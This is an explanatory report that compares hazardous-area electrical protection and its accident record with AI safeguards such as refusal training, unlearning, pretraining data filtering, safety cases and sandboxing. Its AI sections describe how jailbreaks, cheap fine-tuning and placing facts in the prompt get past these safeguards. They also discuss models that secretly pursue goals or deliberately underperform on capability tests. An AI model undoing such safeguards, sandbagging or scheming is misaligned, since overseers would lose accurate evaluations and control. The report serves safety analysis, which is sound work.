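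The sensor in the toluene tank needs a fraction of a watt, so the plant can use intrinsic safety at level "ia". The barrier in the control room must also be "ia". If the plant already has a sensor certified only as "ib", fitting an "ia" barrier will not make it suitable, because a second fault in the sensor might still make it dangerous. The plant could instead buy a sensor that combines "ib" with "mb".

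**The pump motor** is in the pump room, where a worn seal may leak from time to time, so the room is Zone 1. Flameproof, pressurized and increased safety motors are all allowed there. A flameproof casing is impractical for a motor of this size, so the plant chooses pressurization. Parts of the motor may spark, so it needs type px. According to SGS, the 2026 edition of the general requirements adds a requirement for temperature sensors and a shutdown if the motor has a separate cooling fan. The sensors are needed because the motor could overheat if that fan stopped while the motor kept running.

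**The analyser cabinet** is in the same room and measures the purity of samples from the pipe. It contains a heater and relays and uses 500 watts, nearly 800 times what the barrier can supply. A flameproof box is possible, but technicians would have to undo its bolts whenever they adjusted the instrument and protect the joint faces while it was open. A px enclosure with a door is more convenient, though each opening requires cutting the power and purging the enclosure again.

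The analyser also brings toluene into its cabinet, so the clean air may have to dilute a leak as well as keep the pump room's atmosphere out. Moving the cabinet to a Zone 2 area would allow the simpler type pz, and moving it out of the hazardous area would remove the danger from outside gas. In either place, toluene could still leak inside the cabinet.

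## What has failed in service

The solvent plant's engineers might want to know whether the pressurized cabinet they chose for the analyser fails more often than a flameproof box would. Accident records can rarely show this, because calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of units in use, and the records usually include only the number of failures.

### What accident counts leave out

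Dobroski, Stephan and Conti's *Historical Summary of Coal Mine Explosions in the United States, 1981-1994* counts 1,270 ignitions and explosions in underground coal mines over those 14 years. The table adds up the paper's yearly figures for five of the causes.

| Cause | Ignitions and explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Friction from continuous mining machines | 735 | 1 |
| Torches and welding | 181 | 14 |
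| Electrical | 32 | 27 |
| Explosives | 24 | 19 |
| Cigarette lighters | 4 | 23 |

Continuous mining machines, which cut coal with a rotating drum, caused more than half of the ignitions but only one death, presumably because the drum mostly lit small pockets of gas as it released them. Electrical causes accounted for 2.5% of the ignitions and about a third of the deaths.

The electrical figures do not separate flameproof equipment from intrinsically safe equipment or from equipment with no protection. Two explosions, at the Dutch Creek No. 1 Mine in Colorado and the McClure No. 1 Mine in Virginia, account for 22 of the 27 electrical deaths. Investigators of the 1983 McClure explosion could not choose between six possible ignition sources, including a cable fault and the normal operation of a personnel carrier that was not approved for use in gas.

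A defect also appears in accident records only if gas is present when the equipment sparks. In a Zone 2 area with gas present for ten hours a year, a badly closed flameproof box that sparked once a month would have about a three-in-four chance of going 20 years without sparking while gas was present.

### Sparks missing from the motor standard

Many large high-voltage motors in Zone 2 have nothing to keep gas out and rely on construction that should not spark. HSE lists six incidents with such motors in the UK between 1984 and 1991. Five were explosions, three offshore and two onshore. All the motors ran at 6,600 volts or more and were type Ex N, an early British form of the non-sparking type. Before each explosion, gas had entered the casing, either drawn in as the motor cooled or by another route such as shared lubricating oil.

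This count does not prove that non-sparking motors were worse than other kinds, because they were also the most common kind of large high-voltage motor. But a motor could meet the whole non-sparking standard and still ignite gas. The 1985 edition discussed sparks at the joints between the rotor's metal bars and the rings that connect them, but it did not mention sparks from the rotor interrupting stray currents in its core, or any sparking in the stator.

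Later editions addressed the omission slowly. The 1993 edition recognised electrical discharges on heavily contaminated windings and mentioned bare rotor conductors touching other metal parts, but not that this contact is most likely during starting. In 1997 the European standards body CENELEC published extra tests for high-voltage motors, partly in response to the British incidents, and the main standards incorporated them in 2005 and 2007. In 2008 new evidence indicated that stator discharges, where they occur, probably continue the whole time the motor is running, so a purge before the start is not enough.

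The newer tests can detect sparks that nobody predicted. In one, a laboratory starts a sample motor in an explosive mixture. In another, it surrounds the windings with explosive gas and applies 1.5 times the rated voltage for three minutes. The motor passes if nothing ignites. But the tests cover only the conditions that the laboratory reproduces. HSE warns that they represent starts from a standstill, and that a motor that restarts automatically may put more force on its rotor bars and be more likely to spark.

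In 2003, the casing of a gas compressor's motor exploded offshore when the motor started. The compressor had leaked a lot of seal oil, and gas had travelled through the oil system into the lubricating oil that the compressor shared with the motor, and from there into the casing. The motor's marking included an "X", meaning that its certificate set special conditions, in this case pressurization or a purge before starting. The user had not recognised the "X" and had installed neither. Even pressurization might not have prevented the explosion, because the air flow might have been too low to dilute gas from the oil.

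Compressors also violate the usual Zone 2 assumption that sparks and gas leaks are independent. A compressor's oil seals can release gas during a start, when the rotor is also most likely to spark. HSE therefore advises against non-sparking and increased safety motors wherever a gas release might coincide with a start.

In 2006 another large offshore motor overheated after its external cooling fans failed. It should have shut down, but nobody had wired the automatic stop to its starter. The motor ran until it was destroyed, reaching well over 200 °C and giving off thick smoke. HSE says the heat could have ignited flammable gas if any had been present.

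None of these incidents involved a failure of intrinsic safety or of a working pressurization system. The earlier explosions showed that the list of sparks to guard against was incomplete, and in 2003 the system that should have kept gas away from the sparks was missing.

### Enclosures left open or badly closed

A flameproof box cannot contain an explosion while its cover is open. On 17 May 1965, an electrical fault at Cambrian Colliery in south Wales stopped the motor that pulled a coal-cutting plough. Two electricians opened the cover of the motor's switch to find the fault. About 40 minutes after the fault appeared, an explosion killed about 30 men, including the manager and undermanager.

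NMRS's *CAMBRIAN. Rhondda, Glamorganshire. 17th. May, 1965*, a mining history society's summary of the official inquiry, identifies that switch as the point of ignition. Tests showed that removing the cover could cause substantial arcing. Methane had built up because fresh air was escaping before it reached the coalface, through two holes in an air crossing, where one airway passed over another. The holes had been open for at least two and a half hours. The inspector recommended that switches in gassy places have built-in test facilities or, until those were available, a test plug, which would give electricians less reason to open the cover.

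The cause of the explosion that killed 14 people at Appin Colliery in New South Wales on 24 July 1979 is less certain. According to the NSW Government's *1979 Appin Colliery Explosion*, the blast killed three of them and carbon monoxide killed the other 11. Investigators found that only one of the 24 studs on a fan's starter box was in place. Kininmonth's *Appin Colliery explosion reassessed* (2010) explains that the crew had apparently started the fan and found it running backwards. An electrician can correct this inside the starter box, but only with the power off. The fan's cable was live when the explosion happened.

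Two official inquiries reached different conclusions. Judge Goran decided that the explosion began in the starter box. Investigators had found a burn pattern there, and later tests indicated that only an ignition inside the box could have made it. The coroner could not decide between the starter box and a flame safety lamp carried by the deputy, the official in charge of that part of the mine. Such a lamp works on a similar principle to a flameproof box, with a gauze around the flame that should stop an ignition from spreading. The deputy's lamp had defects, and the key for relighting it was missing.

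Kininmonth, a retired senior inspector of mines, argues that the starter box theory requires several mistakes in a row. Gas must have recirculated through the fan without anyone noticing, two officials must have missed or ignored the warning from their lamps, and somebody must have pressed the start button with the cover unsecured. He suggests that gas may instead have seeped into the box earlier and exploded when the crew first switched on the fan, while the studs were still in place. That would account for the burn pattern, and the deputy's lamp could have caused the fatal explosion later. If so, the box contained the first explosion. But the crew would then have had to open the box and carry on working after an explosion inside it.

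On either account, the gas and the electrical work had a common cause. The crew was installing the fan to ventilate a roadway that had had almost no fresh air, possibly for five hours. Any estimate of the explosion risk that treated an open starter box and a gas accumulation as unrelated would have been far too low. The judge recommended, among other things, cutting the power during ventilation changes.

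The investigators of the Dutch Creek explosion were more certain of the cause. On 15 April 1981, stress in the coal seam forced out a large amount of methane and coal dust, and the explosion that followed killed 15 miners. Elam, Lester and colleagues, in *Report of Investigation, Underground Coal Mine Explosion, Dutch Creek No. 1 Mine*, concluded that an electric arc had ignited methane inside an explosion-proof compartment that held a light switch on a continuous mining machine. As Dobroski and colleagues describe, someone had closed the compartment's cover on a piece of wire, which left a gap of more than 0.38 millimetres. The gap let gas in and let flame and burning material out.

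The gap was at least 0.38 millimetres and may have been much wider. A standard joint open by exactly 0.38 millimetres would probably have stopped a gas explosion, because that is a third of methane's maximum experimental safe gap. The burning material may also have mattered, because the safe gap is measured in tests with gas alone.

Several other safeguards were missing or out of order. The lights should have gone off when methane exceeded 2.0%, but nobody had connected them to do so. An unqualified person had wired the switch and fitted the cover, and nobody had checked the joint afterwards. A strip of wood held one of the machine's emergency stop switches in the "run" position. A federal inspector had made limited inspections in both working areas earlier that day.

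Poor upkeep of flameproof equipment was not new. Allison reproduces official comments that the main cable entry on two machines at Eppleton Colliery, in north-east England, was seldom in flameproof condition when in use. An electrician told the inquest that he had found the cable box on a coal loader broken away. This is evidence of poor maintenance, regardless of what ignited the gas there.

### Pressure from leaks and electric arcs

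A strong, tightly closed box can also be dangerous without an explosion. IMCA's *Fatality* (2017), a safety notice from a marine contractors' association, describes an engineer who was unscrewing the cover of an explosion-proof enclosure during a routine task. Sample gas or compressed air had leaked from components inside and built up pressure. The cover, 35 centimetres across and weighing about 6 kilograms, flew off and killed him.

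The notice does not give the pressure, but even 1 bar above outside pressure would have pushed on that cover with a force of about 9,600 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne. The enclosure had no pressure gauge and no way to release pressure. Users cannot just drill a vent, because the hole might let flame out. IMCA passes on advice to work with manufacturers on a fix that keeps the certification valid.

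Short circuits are another source of pressure. Berry and Gillenwater (1986), in *Development of High Voltage Permissible Loadcenter*, report 76 tests for the US Bureau of Mines. They struck arcs between copper rods 15 centimetres apart in a sealed steel vessel, using a 15,000-volt supply and currents of up to 10,000 amperes for up to a quarter of a second. They also varied the free volume from about 0.12 to 1.05 cubic metres. The highest pressures were:

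| Test | Highest pressure above the outside air |
|---|---|
| Methane explosion alone | 4.7 bar |
| Arc in air alone | 6.6 bar |
| Arc and methane explosion together | 9.5 bar |

The arc alone could produce more pressure than the gas alone. It also made the methane burn faster. The methane took about three-quarters of a second to burn with a brief, weak arc, but burned within a quarter of a second with a 5,000-ampere arc.

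In a vessel with a free volume of 0.53 cubic metres, quadrupling the current raised the combined pressure by only about 30%. Berry and Gillenwater think the walls had begun to absorb heat as fast as the arc supplied it. With the strongest arc in air, adding bricks to increase the surface area inside the same vessel cut the average pressure from 6.1 to 4.3 bar. Real equipment has many internal surfaces, so its pressures are probably lower than those in the bare test vessel.

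An error in the gas measurements had the opposite effect. Long after the tests, the researchers discovered that they had used about 6% methane instead of the intended 9% or so, which would have burned more strongly. The true worst case for an arc and methane together could therefore be higher or lower than 9.5 bar. They recommended a stricter rule for high-voltage enclosures. If the ordinary explosion test produced more than 6.9 bar, the manufacturer would have to change the design or show that the pressure stayed below 8.6 bar when a powerful arc ignited the gas.

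Australian researchers studied the same problem in the 1990s. *Arc faults in underground electrical enclosures* (2018), a review by the mining equipment manufacturer Ampcontrol, summarises their work. A 1990 study found that an arc could rupture a flameproof enclosure or make it throw out glowing material, and that the power system's protective devices were unlikely to keep the pressure at an acceptable level. But the research as a whole suggested that typical enclosures could generally withstand the faults expected at the time.

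Ampcontrol considers that reassurance out of date. Mines now use larger machines, which allow higher fault currents, and voltages have risen from about 1,000 volts to as much as 11,000. Enclosures have not become much stronger. Computer-aided design has let manufacturers remove spare metal, and tighter joints with rubber seals release less pressure. Mines often fit a resistor that limits the current when one conductor touches earth, but it does nothing when two supply conductors short together, which is much rarer. Ampcontrol has a commercial interest in new equipment, but a safety margin measured with smaller fault currents is weak evidence that today's machines are safe.

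### What happens as equipment ages

Some plants use explosion-protected equipment that is more than 40 years old. The Energy Institute's *Investigation into the ignition risks due to the ageing effects* (2020) examined whether such equipment becomes more likely to ignite gas as it ages. The institute, a professional body for the energy industry, commissioned the testing company Intertek to do the work. Intertek sent a questionnaire to member companies, inspected equipment at a coastal refinery, an inland gas plant and four coastal terminals, and tested samples that companies had taken out of service.

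The study found little evidence that ageing in itself increases the ignition risk. It found four common kinds of deterioration: corrosion, water getting in past poor seals, plastic weakened by sunlight or other conditions, and labels that had become unreadable or fallen off. Some plastic enclosures looked badly worn but still passed impact and water tests. This broadly fits the Bergen joint tests, in which rusty flanges still stopped explosions. Inspectors have little guidance on how to tell equipment that only looks worn from equipment that is unsafe.

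The evidence is limited because Intertek had only a few samples of each type and could not open equipment that was in operation. An outside inspection can find rust or a missing bolt, but not a component that a workshop had added inside. The Energy Institute warns against applying the result to types of equipment that Intertek did not test.

The study focused on flameproof, increased safety and non-sparking equipment. It left out pressurized equipment because there are relatively few units and their main protection is fail-safe. The small number of units also helps explain why pressurized equipment appears so rarely in accident records. Calling the protection fail-safe assumes that the automatic shutdown works, but nobody had connected the cooling shutdown on the motor that destroyed itself in 2006.

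The study's questionnaire covered intrinsically safe equipment, but the later stages left it out. The institute's committee expected owners to replace this equipment more often, as electronics change. Ageing would also be hard to detect without the equipment's detailed drawings and certification reports. The study therefore has no test results on whether old intrinsically safe circuits stay safe.

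A missing label may be serious, because without it an inspector may not know which gas group or temperature class the equipment suits, or which barrier a sensor needs. Some companies fix their own engraved tags to equipment and keep the details in a site register.

### Has an intrinsically safe circuit ever caused an explosion?

The accident evidence is consistent with the claim, sometimes made, that no intrinsically safe circuit has ever caused an explosion, but it does not establish it. HSE's history covers only motors, so it could not have included a sensor circuit. At Dutch Creek, the mining machine had intrinsically safe radio controls, but the investigators traced the ignition to the light switch. The US list of 32 electrical ignitions does not identify the type of protection, so an intrinsically safe circuit could have caused one of them.

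Even a record with no explosions would only put an upper limit on the true rate. If *m* explosions are expected, the chance of seeing none is exp(−*m*), which is about 5% when *m* is 3. So if a million intrinsically safe circuits each ran for a year in Zone 2 without an explosion, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three explosions per million circuits a year.

The rate of dangerous sparks could be much higher than that. If only about 1 spark in 900 occurs when gas is present, as in the earlier estimate for Zone 2, three explosions would imply about 2,600 sparks strong enough to ignite gas, or one a year for every 380 circuits. Intrinsic safety is probably far better than this, but the evidence for it comes mainly from calculations and tests, because many faults could occur without causing an explosion.

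The claim also depends on which circuits count as intrinsically safe. If a technician fits the wrong barrier and the circuit ignites gas, defenders of the method could say that the circuit was no longer intrinsically safe. By the same argument, the box at Dutch Creek would not count as a flameproof failure, because it had a wire in its joint and so was not in flameproof condition. A fair comparison has to judge both methods by the equipment as people actually installed and maintained it.

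The 1913 explosion at Senghenydd Colliery in Wales, which killed more than 400 people, shows why low-power circuits need testing. Lawyers for the owners argued that sparks from the mine's battery-powered signalling bells were too weak to ignite gas, but the official report treated those sparks and sparks from falling rock as the two apparent sources of ignition. The bells ran on a low-power circuit, but it was not intrinsically safe in the modern sense because nobody had shown that its energy was too low to ignite gas.

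IEC publishes a separate standard for inspecting installations, last revised in 2023. Its checks on intrinsically safe circuits give an idea of what can go wrong. They cover unauthorized modifications, the barrier, cables and their screens, earth connections, and the separation of these circuits from others. IEC warns that an installation can work correctly even when its explosion protection is not intact.

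### How each method tends to fail

That warning applies to all the methods, but the defects differ in what causes them and in how an inspector could find them.

| Method | Typical cause of failure | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic safety | A wrong barrier, an added device or a lost earth connection | By comparing the circuit with its drawings and measuring the earth connection |
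| Flameproof enclosure | A cover left open, missing bolts or an object in the joint | By checking the bolts and the gap |
| Pressurized enclosure | A missing air system, or an air failure that does not trigger the alarm or trip | From the alarm, or by testing the alarm and trip |
| Increased safety and non-sparking types | Dirt, water or a source of sparks that the standard left out | By inspecting seals and windings, or by testing a sample in explosive gas |

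Of these designs, only the pressurized enclosure is meant to give a warning when it fails, and it can do so only if someone has connected and tested the controls. The user in 2003 had no such system, and so got no warning.

Flameproof defects are easier to see. In IEC's "close inspection", an inspector uses tools to find faults such as loose bolts, normally without needing to open the enclosure or switch off the power. Such a check could have found the 23 missing studs at Appin. But an inspection helps only if it comes after the last work on the box. At Dutch Creek, the dangerous gap appeared when someone closed the cover, so a routine inspection the week before might have found nothing wrong.

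A wrong barrier is harder to spot, because an inspector can't tell it from the right one without the circuit's documents. Sparks inside a non-sparking motor are even harder to spot. Before the standards recognised stator discharges, an inspector could have checked every listed requirement and still approved a motor that produced these discharges.

Human acts played a clearer part than wear in the mine explosions. The ignitions at Cambrian and Dutch Creek followed work on electrical equipment, as did the one at Appin if the judge was right. Wear matters more for increased safety and non-sparking equipment, which depends on seals and clean insulation to prevent sparks. Wear can also disable a pressurized enclosure's sensors without any visible sign.

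Intrinsic safety allows maintenance on live circuits, but opening a live flameproof switch, as the electricians did at Cambrian, removes its protection just when a tool or a loose wire might cause an arc.

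## AI safeguards that limit what a model is able to do

AI developers have a choice similar to the one between intrinsic safety and a flameproof box. They can try to build a model that lacks a dangerous ability, or build one that has it and restrain its use.

Most of the research concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers then fine-tune the model to answer questions usefully by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. If somebody asks the finished model how to make a virus spread more easily, it may decline to explain or be unable to.

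The comparison with explosion protection is this report's own, as no published version seems to exist. But in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied four broader ideas from safety engineering to machine learning, including inherently safe design, which excludes a hazard instead of controlling it. Their example is filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen, rather than adding equipment to stop the hydrogen igniting. In machine learning, they took the idea to mean using models that people can interpret and leaving out data that has no causal link to the outcome. They did not propose removing abilities from models, perhaps because most models then did one narrow task.

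### Refusing and being unable

Developers usually teach a model to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge needed to answer may stay in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that this training often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

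Two common ways to get past the wrapper are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway, and further fine-tuning, which anyone who can download the weights can do. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, points out that suppressing knowledge could work only where users reach the model through interfaces that its developer monitors.

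Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means removing knowledge after pretraining. One such method, circuit-breaking, trains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal signals. But fine-tuning can consistently undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. That is very little training for learning a difficult subject, so most of the knowledge probably remained in the model after unlearning.

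### How data filtering works

Pretraining data filtering aims to stop a model from ever learning about a harmful subject. The developer chooses the subject, finds and removes the text about it, and trains a model on the rest. The developer then tests the model on both the harmful subject and other subjects.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) focuses on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. It uses WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related facts that are harmless in themselves, as a proxy for a model's ability to give such help.

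Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so filtering must use little computation per document. The researchers first searched for listed keywords, such as "pathogen", and kept the documents that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell dangerous biology from other text, could then check the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second check and removed every document with two or more keywords, 8.42% of the pretraining collection.

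The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They compared these with a model trained on the same number of tokens of unfiltered data.

Multiple-choice tests can make it hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model could therefore beat chance without knowing any biology. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

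Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. With chance at 25%, the filter removed this share of the knowledge that the test could detect:

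(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33, or a third

The other two-thirds remained. The studies' results may differ partly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier, the program that labels each document, can score well in tests but filter poorly. When they added the classifier that scored best on artificial test documents as a second check, their filter got worse and the harmful score rose slightly. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

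### Filtering words instead of whole documents

An article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence on food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Keeping it may matter more than expected, because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

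Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read these tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

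The researchers measured how well each model predicted medical text and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. To match the largest model with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered one. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

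A model without medical knowledge can still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the models with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily distinguish the kind of text it has trained on from the kind it has not. The model trained with document filtering did worse, because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

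A model that cannot answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer. One filtered model, for example, listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. Refusal training can reduce this problem without hiding any knowledge.

### How much training brings the ability back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit-breaking.

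Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. Restoring medical ability to their largest document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as much text as restoring it after unlearning, while with placeholders it took 13 times as much. The two studies used different subjects and unlearning methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Rathi and Radford also looked for the fine-tuning settings that restored each model fastest. *DETER* (2026), a more recent study of suppressing abilities during pretraining, does the same and notes that stronger fine-tuning has substantially reduced the durability reported for some other defences. Measured resistance therefore depends partly on how hard the testers tried to restore the ability.

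The least encouraging evidence comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict missing amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. They are useful in medicine but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and then trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, as described in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

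The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. For viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% for other proteins.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Even the largest model recovered its lost ability within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The fine-tuning took at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which would cost under $80 in rented computing. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues say it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

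They also estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for somebody who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect the data to be harder to get. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

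This argument is plausible for specialist laboratory knowledge but weak for proteins, because most of the relevant viral sequences are public. Filtering hinders people who lack the removed material much more than people who have it. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or to the models.

### Supplying the missing facts

A user can supply the facts a filtered model lacks in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit-breaking was the better defence on this test because it interferes with how a model uses harmful text, whatever the text's source. The table compares the two defences.

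| Attack | Circuit-breaking alone | Filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text | Soon fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning on text like that removed | Fails much sooner than filtering | Shows substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Holds | Fails |
| Fine-tuning, then putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Models with both defences failed the last test too.

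A search tool can put the answer in the prompt automatically. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the answer directly, so the model might add little. This argument is convincing when the answer is a single fact, but less so if a capable model can collect facts from many papers, explain them and help with the next step.

The search tool is most like a battery connected on the sensor's side of the barrier in the pump room. A filtered model's weights still lack the dangerous facts, but search results come from outside the weights. Fine-tuning is more like fitting the wrong barrier, because it changes the limit itself.

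In both fields, a limit on one component protects only if someone controls what else is connected to it. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore has to cover its search tools, its stored memory and any later training. A developer can control these while it keeps the weights private, partly through the containment measures in the next section, but loses that control once the weights are public.

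The filter can also leave gaps. Rathi and Radford showed that even a few more labelling errors make filtering noticeably less effective. They warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether a model could develop such a skill from harmless data that a filter had correctly left in. Nobody yet knows how likely this is in large models.

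### The price is useful knowledge

An intrinsically safe circuit cannot run a pump motor, and a filtered model similarly lacks some useful knowledge. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has good uses. For example, a fact about how viruses spread may help someone develop a vaccine.

Developers can adjust how much harmless knowledge they give up when they filter out harmful text. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed every document that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text, but lowering it too far mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in any harmless subject, but most of the harmful knowledge also remained. Rathi and Radford saw a slight drop in biology when they removed medical tokens.

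Hacking is likely to be harder to filter than biology, because people have to find a flaw in a program before they can either repair or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when the skill is so closely tied to defence.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Two earlier groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents works. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

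A developer could reduce what legitimate users lose through filtering by offering two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted users. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping dual-use facts in a separate database that only trusted users' models can search. This would rely on a filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt, which an attacker can also exploit by putting the answer there.

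It is hard to tell how far companies have gone with this. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of training a model, describes removing personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. The developer also relied on safety training after pretraining.

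### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

A developer may also find that a model lacks a dangerous ability without having removed anything. This finding can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) helped establish the main kinds of argument used in safety cases for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes three levels: the model is unable to cause the harm, controls would stop it, or it is aligned, meaning it would not try.

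According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), an inability argument has to show that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. The argument can be direct, based on tests of the action itself under realistic conditions, or indirect, based on tests for a skill that the action is supposed to require.

In 2025, Google DeepMind made an indirect argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued that causing such harm would require both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly the model's understanding of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two.

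*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions the first step. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without any stealth. If a model could do similar damage in one action, a low score for stealth would not show that it was safe. The early standard for non-sparking motors had a similar weakness because its list of sparks was incomplete.

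The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. They add that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are trying to improve them. An inability argument of this kind may therefore no longer hold for the next model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building a system, to justify releasing it. In older safety-critical industries, the safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life. Data filtering is closer to this approach because the developer chooses the limit before training begins, though tests are still needed to show whether the filtering worked.

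### When a refusal counts as an inability

Tests of ability are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. A model that refuses, or one that deliberately performs badly, can get the same low score as a model that lacks the knowledge. Fine-tuning can help distinguish hidden abilities from missing ones, because a hidden ability should return quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability.

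An ability that appears quickly during fine-tuning was not necessarily there all along. Maiwald and colleagues' smallest protein models had never trained on viral proteins, yet they caught up with the unfiltered models by the first check, 500 steps into fine-tuning. A tester therefore needs to compare the model with a similar one that is known to lack the ability, and a filtered model can serve this purpose.

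Some safety-case terminology hides the difference. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their arguments. They call an argument "intrinsic" if it relies on the model's internal properties and "control-based" if it relies on external restrictions. A refusal counts as intrinsic if it comes from training and control-based if it comes from a separate filter.

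This is a reasonable way to record where a safeguard is located. But one of their examples of an intrinsic argument is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and another, given beside it, relies on training the system to refuse. Refusal training cannot support the first claim, because brief fine-tuning may remove the refusal and leave the ability. Filtering supports it better but not fully, since fine-tuning on the missing material can restore the ability for less than $100 in the cases above.

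## AI safeguards that contain or exclude

Some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are also useful, so developers often leave them in a model. They can still use two other kinds of safeguard. Containment limits what the model can reach, so that a bad action does less damage. Exclusion keeps dangerous requests, or the people likely to make them, away from the model.

Containment matters most for agents. An agent is a model linked to software that carries out the model's instructions, so it can open files, run programs and use websites. Suppose the solvent plant uses an agent to correct its maintenance records. The agent needs the records and a way to run small programs on them, but not the plant's passwords, the pump controls or the internet.

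### Sandboxes, permissions and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's programs run. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, enforces the limits, so they do not depend on how the model behaves. Permissions set what the agent may do inside the sandbox. For example, the plant could let the agent read every record but change only this year's. Network isolation blocks connections to other computers or allows them only to listed addresses.

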